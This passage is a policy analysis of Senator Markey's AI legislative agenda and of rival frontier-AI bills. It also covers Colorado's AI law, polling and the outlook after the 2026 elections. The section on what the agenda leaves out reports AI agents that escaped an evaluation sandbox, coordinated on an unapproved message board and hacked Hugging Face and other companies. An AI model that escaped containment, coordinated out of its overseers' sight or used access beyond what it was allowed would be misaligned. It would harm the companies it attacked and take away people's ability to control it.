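Markey's approach would set a federal minimum that states can exceed. It would protect people in states that have passed no AI laws, but it would not give companies the single rule they want. A compromise would override state laws only on subjects where the federal law was at least as strict as most of them. That standard would be hard to define, but it would give companies a single rule on those subjects in return for accepting a strong federal law.

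### What happened to Colorado's AI law?

Colorado tried something close to the AI Civil Rights Act. In May 2024, it became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by algorithms in jobs, housing, credit and other important decisions. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers would have had to assess their systems every year. People would have had a chance to appeal decisions to a human. Only the state attorney general could have sued.

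Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. Businesses complained about the cost and the vague definition of discrimination. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. Trump then singled out the law in his executive order, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case.

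In May 2026, before the court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments. It still requires notices, explanations of unfavorable decisions, a chance to correct data and a form of human review.

Supporters of a national rule can point out that Colorado's own leaders found their law too burdensome. Polis had supported a federal pause on state AI laws. Companies also spent two years preparing for rules that never took effect.

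But Colorado fixed the problem without Congress, and the harm to companies in other states was limited. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. A flawed federal law would have applied nationwide, and Congress might have taken far longer to change it. So Colorado's retreat is weak evidence for overriding state laws, although federal pressure may have sped it up.

Colorado's experience is a stronger warning about the AI Civil Rights Act, which goes further than the law Colorado abandoned by including independent auditors, private lawsuits and penalties based on revenue. Its duties would also begin immediately, whereas Colorado gave companies almost two years and then postponed its law anyway. Because Colorado's original law never took effect, nobody knows whether its assessments would have reduced discrimination. The replacement law may at least show how often people ask for a human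 review and how often they win.

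## How does the agenda compare with rival plans, and can it pass?

Markey's eleven bills cover what AI does to workers, children, patients and neighborhoods. None deals with the dangers of the most capable AI systems, which other members of Congress have tried to address. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, so Markey should find it easier to get hearings and votes, but most of his bills still lack the Republican support they would need to become law.

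### What the agenda leaves out

Markey's bills wouldn't require companies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before release to see whether they can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Companies also wouldn't have to protect the models from theft or keep the ability to shut them down if people lost control of them. The bills don't settle who is liable when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, harms a stranger.

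Six days after Markey released the agenda, Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agent had done it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, explain that the agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, while OpenAI was evaluating it. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

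None of Markey's bills would have applied to these incidents, and the omission looks deliberate. He couldn't have known about the Hugging Face break-in on July 10, but the security of frontier models was already a major political issue. President Trump had signed an executive order about it on June 2, and his administration had just lifted export controls on two Anthropic models after a standoff with the company.

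Markey has worked on extreme risks before. In 2023, he introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons and another, with Republican Ted Budd, to assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He left both subjects out of the agenda, although his office calls it a "comprehensive framework" and writes in the introduction that policymakers should address AI's risks "before they take root".

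### Should present harms come first?

Congress knows much more about how tenants get rejected than about how AI systems might go rogue. Researchers can count how often hiring software rejects applicants, and agencies have decades of experience with discrimination, workplace injuries and electricity rates. By contrast, a test for dangerous AI abilities could be outdated before an agency finished writing the rule requiring it.

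Some researchers also see talk of future catastrophe as a distraction. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two coauthors argued in 2023 that lawmakers should focus on the harm companies already do with automated systems. Markey made a similar complaint when he announced the agenda. There is also a case for dividing the work among senators. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, knows more about hacking than Markey does, while Markey has spent decades on privacy and communications.

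The argument on the other side is that some AI harms could be far larger and impossible to undo. A company can fix a biased tenant score and pay the people it hurt, but nobody could do that after an engineered pandemic. To take an invented figure, suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that AI helps someone kill a million people. That averages out to 1,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a lot of testing. Much of the disagreement is about whether the real probability is far higher or close to zero.

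Many people who build these systems take the danger seriously. In July, more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the government to preserve the option to "buy time" if AI becomes too powerful to manage safely, according to Lau and colleagues. They didn't call for a pause. The request seems unlikely to be advertising, because it asks for tools that could slow their own work, although their employers may benefit from making AI sound powerful.

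The Hugging Face break-in also makes it harder to separate present harms from future ones, since it happened to a real company. Rules on both could coexist, because testing a model for hacking ability doesn't weaken protections for warehouse workers. They would compete mainly for Senate floor time and FTC staff. One senator can reasonably specialize in present harms, but Congress as a whole would take a serious risk by doing the same.

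### What is in Warner's framework?

Warner released his own plan on July 21, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. The main frontier bill in Senator Warner's office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* is the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061). It would:

- require frontier models to go through testing led by the National Security Agency (NSA) before release
- create a public registry of frontier models
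- set up a database to which companies could voluntarily report safety and security incidents
- direct agencies to develop ways to protect the AI supply chain from foreign adversaries

The NSA is a sensible choice for testing models' hacking skills, because it employs some of the government's best hackers. It is less suited to judging biological risks, and its secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to check its work. Warner's summary doesn't mention any power to block a model that does badly, so a company might still be free to release a model even if the NSA found that it could shut down a city's water system.

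Even a strict test before release might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was still evaluating the system when it escaped. A rule to prevent similar break-ins would have to cover how companies contain models during their own tests.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, compares the incident database to aviation's safety reporting system. Voluntary reporting works fairly well in aviation, partly because pilots who report their mistakes get some protection from penalties. Without a similar incentive, AI companies would have good reasons not to report their worst incidents.

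Warner's plan overlaps with Markey's on data centers. It would require operators to report their energy and water use to the states, and companies planning a new center to report its expected use at least 180 days before opening. Markey's reporting bill covers only centers that are already running, so Warner's plan has the advantage of earlier notice, though the building would be nearly finished by the 180-day deadline.

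Warner would also use bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year. On $1 billion of chips, the company would save $210 million in tax that year. Under the normal schedule, it would save about $42 million in the first year and the rest over the next five. One of his bills would allow the tax break only for data centers with a gold or platinum green building certificate.

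Another, the National Workforce Transition Fund Act, would take bonus depreciation away from AI data centers for five years and spend the revenue on retraining and other help for workers. This links the money to the harm, which Markey's Equal Tax Act does not do. But if both of Warner's bills passed, a company would gain nothing from the green certificate during those five years. Much of the revenue would also be temporary, since companies would take the postponed deductions later.

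The rest of Warner's framework includes a bill that would require AI agents to act in their users' interests, and one that would keep federal agencies from buying models that can generate sexual images of children. It has nothing comparable to Markey's rules on biased hiring software, workplace monitoring or the information chatbots keep about children. Congress could enact most of both plans together.

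### Bills on liability, disclosure and shutdown

A bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would hold the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking by those agents, Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Federal hacking law mainly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so prosecutors would struggle with a case where no employee intended the break-in.

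Civil liability could make companies more careful without the government telling them how. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of causing $3 million in damage to a hospital, and better containment would cost $1 million. A company that expected to pay for the damage would spend the $1 million. But civil liability works badly for catastrophes, because no company could pay for millions of deaths. Criminal liability could discourage useful safety tests if it covered honest accidents.

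Victims may have some claims under existing law. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

In September, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed requiring certain AI companies to disclose information, with the FTC as the enforcer (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Their approach is milder than Markey's. Disclosure helps researchers and customers spot problems, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model after describing the danger. The proposal would also add to the work that Markey's bills would give the FTC.

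Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft provides for outside evaluators, who would not need a license. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. This would protect companies from arbitrary bans, but it is hard to prove that a risk is imminent when nobody has used the model yet. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company said it would rewrite that part.

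Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, so it has an interest in the details. It has also supported increasingly strong state safety bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, according to Lau and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who wrote it | Main rule | Would it have applied to the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's agenda | Markey and partners | Limits on particular uses of AI | No |
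| Secure AI Development Act | Warner | NSA tests before release | Probably not directly |
| Agent liability bill | Hawley and Murphy | Criminal and civil liability for hacking | Probably, after the fact |
| Disclosure bill | Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford | Disclosure, enforced by the FTC | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Outside evaluation; a court could block a model | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Developers must be able to slow or shut down their most powerful systems | Possibly, once staff noticed |
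| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others | Federal oversight of development and deployment | Possibly |

The AI Kill Switch Act deals most directly with loss of control, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time, which is difficult when hundreds of agents are working at once. The FRONTIER Act could cover a system still under development, as OpenAI's was, and has three sponsors from each party. Markey could fill the gap in his agenda quickly by supporting a Senate version of either bill.

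### Who supports Markey's bills, and who opposes them?

Unions, civil rights groups and consumer advocates provide most of the agenda's support. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers and warehouse workers, back the Warehouse Worker Protection Act. National Nurses United wants a legal right to override AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law promotes the AI Civil Rights Act. Common Sense Media supports the chatbot bill, and Public Citizen supports the data center reporting bill.

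Most of these groups usually agree with Democrats, so their support is weak evidence that Republicans will vote for the bills. The Teamsters are an exception. They endorsed no presidential candidate in 2024, and their leader spoke at the Republican convention. Hawley has worked with them on other labor bills, which may help explain why he sponsors this one.

Trade associations have objected to the children's bills in Congress and to state versions of several others:

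- The Computer & Communications Industry Association criticized several of the Senate Commerce Committee's children's bills.
- The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the state's 2025 No Robo Bosses Act.
- The California Retailers Association opposed the state's warehouse quota law before it passed in 2021.
- The California Hospital Association opposed the state bill most like the Right to Override Act.

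National business groups would probably make similar arguments if Markey's bills came close to a vote. Outside the business world, EFF objects to the chatbot bill on privacy grounds.

### What do the polls measure?

The four polls in the agenda measure people's general mood about AI. The Pew Research Center asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, and half chose "more concerned than excited". A parent worried about chatbots and an engineer worried about extinction would both give that answer, though they might want very different laws.

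The other three polls have the same limitation. NBC News asked voters to compare AI's risks with its benefits, The Economist and YouGov asked about the pace of AI development, and Gallup asked members of Generation Z how they felt about AI. The answer that development is too fast arguably fits a frontier bill better than any of Markey's, since none of his eleven bills would slow AI model development except by delaying data centers.

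Some older polls are more useful because they asked about particular uses of AI. In December 2022, Pew found that 71 percent of Americans opposed employers using AI to make final hiring decisions, while 7 percent favored it. Sixty-one percent opposed using AI to track workers' movements. These results support the aims of the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act, but Pew didn't mention in its questions what such rules would cost.

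In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 percent of respondents chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The alternative was to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Support usually falls when a question mentions a drawback, so 80 percent is impressive. But the question was about rules in general, and the same people could disagree about independent audits or a federal certificate for data centers.

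### What did the 2026 elections change?

Markey won both elections easily. In the September 1 primary, he beat Representative Seth Moulton, who is 33 years younger, by 64.9 to 35.1 percent with about 96 percent of ballots counted, according to Lee's *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary* (2026). In November, he defeated Republican John Deaton, a lawyer and former Marine, according to WAMC's *Massachusetts U.S. Sen. Markey declared winner in reelection bid* (2026). Markey got 63 percent of the vote.

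In a speech on December 1, Markey called the midterms a referendum on AI and data centers. According to *Author of the 1996 Telecom Act, Sen. Markey* (Saxena, 2026), he said voters wanted protections and would remain unsatisfied if their representatives came back in two years without any. His plan had the same six parts as in July, with no new heading for frontier models.

Markey's claim about a referendum is hard to support. Data centers were an issue in some races, but voters also had opinions about prices and President Trump. Markey's own result is not much evidence either, since comparing it with Governor Maura Healey's doesn't show that AI won him many extra votes. Healey, who promised to lower costs and protect residents from Trump, got 62 percent in the same election, according to *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026).

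The new Democratic majorities matter more for Markey's bills. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, including two independents, and about 259 of the 435 House seats. Democrats will also chair every committee.

**Markey's committee role.** Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, where Markey will probably remain a senior member. He has been the top Democrat on the Small Business Committee since 2025, so he is likely to chair it. None of his eleven bills would normally go to that committee, but he could hold hearings on their cost to small employers, one of the best objections to them. Bernie Sanders, who supports the warehouse bill, is in line to chair the committee that handles all three worker bills.

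The new Democratic leadership team includes Schatz, Warner and Murphy (Stanton 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). All three have sponsored frontier AI bills that would compete with Markey's for floor time. But Schatz, the next majority whip, also introduced the No Robot Bosses Act with Markey, and two other team members, Sanders and Cory Booker, sponsor the Equal Tax Act.

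Democrats also disagree among themselves. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* contrasts progressives such as Sanders, who want to stop new data centers, with Representative Scott Peters of California, who called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Markey may gain an ally in Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's original AI law, who won a House seat.

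### Which of the eleven bills have the most support?

This ranking is based on Republican cosponsors, committee action, votes, and overlap with other bills, especially any that have passed a chamber. It measures political support, not the bills' quality. There is very little evidence for the order of the last five.

| Rank | Bill | Republican support | Furthest stage | Overlap with other bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
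| 1 | COPPA 2.0 | Bill Cassidy is a lead sponsor | Passed both chambers in different versions | The House's KIDS Act |
| 2 | Youth AI Privacy Act | Republicans amended it and let it through on a voice vote | Through committee | The GUARD and CHATBOT Acts, also through committee |
| 3 | Warehouse Worker Protection Act | Hawley and Roger Marshall | In committee | State quota laws |
| 4 | Data center certificate draft | None known | Draft | Its rule on grid costs resembles a bill the House passed 417 to 3 |
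| 5 | No Robot Bosses Act | James Moylan, who can't vote on final passage | In committee | California's SB 947 |
| 6 | AI Environmental Impacts Act | None known | Introduced | Warner's disclosure bill |
| 7 | Right to Override Act | None known | Introduced | A bipartisan House bill on automated denials in Medicare Advantage |
| 8 | Stop Spying Bosses Act | None known | In committee | None that has passed a chamber |
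| 9 | Eliminating BIAS Act | None known | In committee | None that has passed a chamber |
| 10 | AI Civil Rights Act | None known | Introduced | None that has passed a chamber |
| 11 | Equal Tax Act | None known | Introduced | None that has passed a chamber |

The data center draft ranks fourth because of one provision, which would make data centers pay for grid upgrades. Many Republicans want that, but there is no sign that they want the draft's FCC certificate, union agreements or clean power rule. The reporting bill seems easier to pass than the whole draft, since it only requires companies to provide information. Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer lead the House version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

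Some of Markey's Republican partners may not be in the Senate long enough to help. Cassidy's and Marshall's current terms end in January 2027, while Hawley's runs until 2031.

### What could pass in 2027?

The current Congress has done little on AI. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Unless COPPA 2.0 passes in the last weeks of the session, Markey will have to reintroduce it along with the rest of his agenda.

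With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans to end debate on a bill. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House if everyone voted. Abolishing the 60-vote rule would let Democrats end debate without Republican votes, but they would still need those votes to override a veto. Abolishing it also looks unlikely, because Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to change how the filibuster works.

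Winning 11 Republicans may not be much harder than winning four. Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, told Newsweek that a bill moderate enough to win four might attract a dozen or more, Stevenson reported. A dozen would bring the total to 68, one more than an override needs. But Trump would probably be willing to sign a bill with that much Republican support anyway.

COPPA 2.0 has the best chance of passing. The Senate has already passed it without objection. In 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has promised to "rein in Big Tech", and Democratic leaders may be more willing to accept the Senate's wording on state laws. The Youth AI Privacy Act could pass as part of the same package, perhaps with Ted Cruz's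 parental controls.

Parts of the worker and data center bills have a better chance of passing than the full bills. A requirement to disclose warehouse quotas, for example, would be easier for Republicans to accept than a new ergonomics standard. Markey could also try to attach a short provision to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill. This year's House version already includes a program for reporting AI incidents at the Pentagon.

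The AI Civil Rights Act has little chance while Trump is president, because he rejects its central idea, disparate impact. The Equal Tax Act could avoid the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation, but Trump could still veto it, and even a Democratic House might not pass it. Richard Neal, a Massachusetts Democrat, is in line to chair the committee that writes tax bills. When he last chaired it, his 2021 plan set the top capital gains rate at 25 percent and left out a tax on gains at death.

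Democrats may bring up some of these bills anyway. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute expects them to pass popular proposals they know Trump will veto, to show voters what the party would do after 2028. These votes wouldn't protect anyone yet, but they would force senators to take positions and committees to fix the drafting mistakes.

Markey can also get some results without passing a law. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so Democrats could demand data centers' water records or OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in. They could also ask the FTC why it isn't enforcing existing laws. The Senate's power over appointments is harder to use. Democrats can refuse to confirm Trump's choices for the FTC and FCC, but agencies with empty seats would struggle to do the work in Markey's bills.

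His new term runs until January 2033, so he could introduce whatever is left again under the next president, in 2029.
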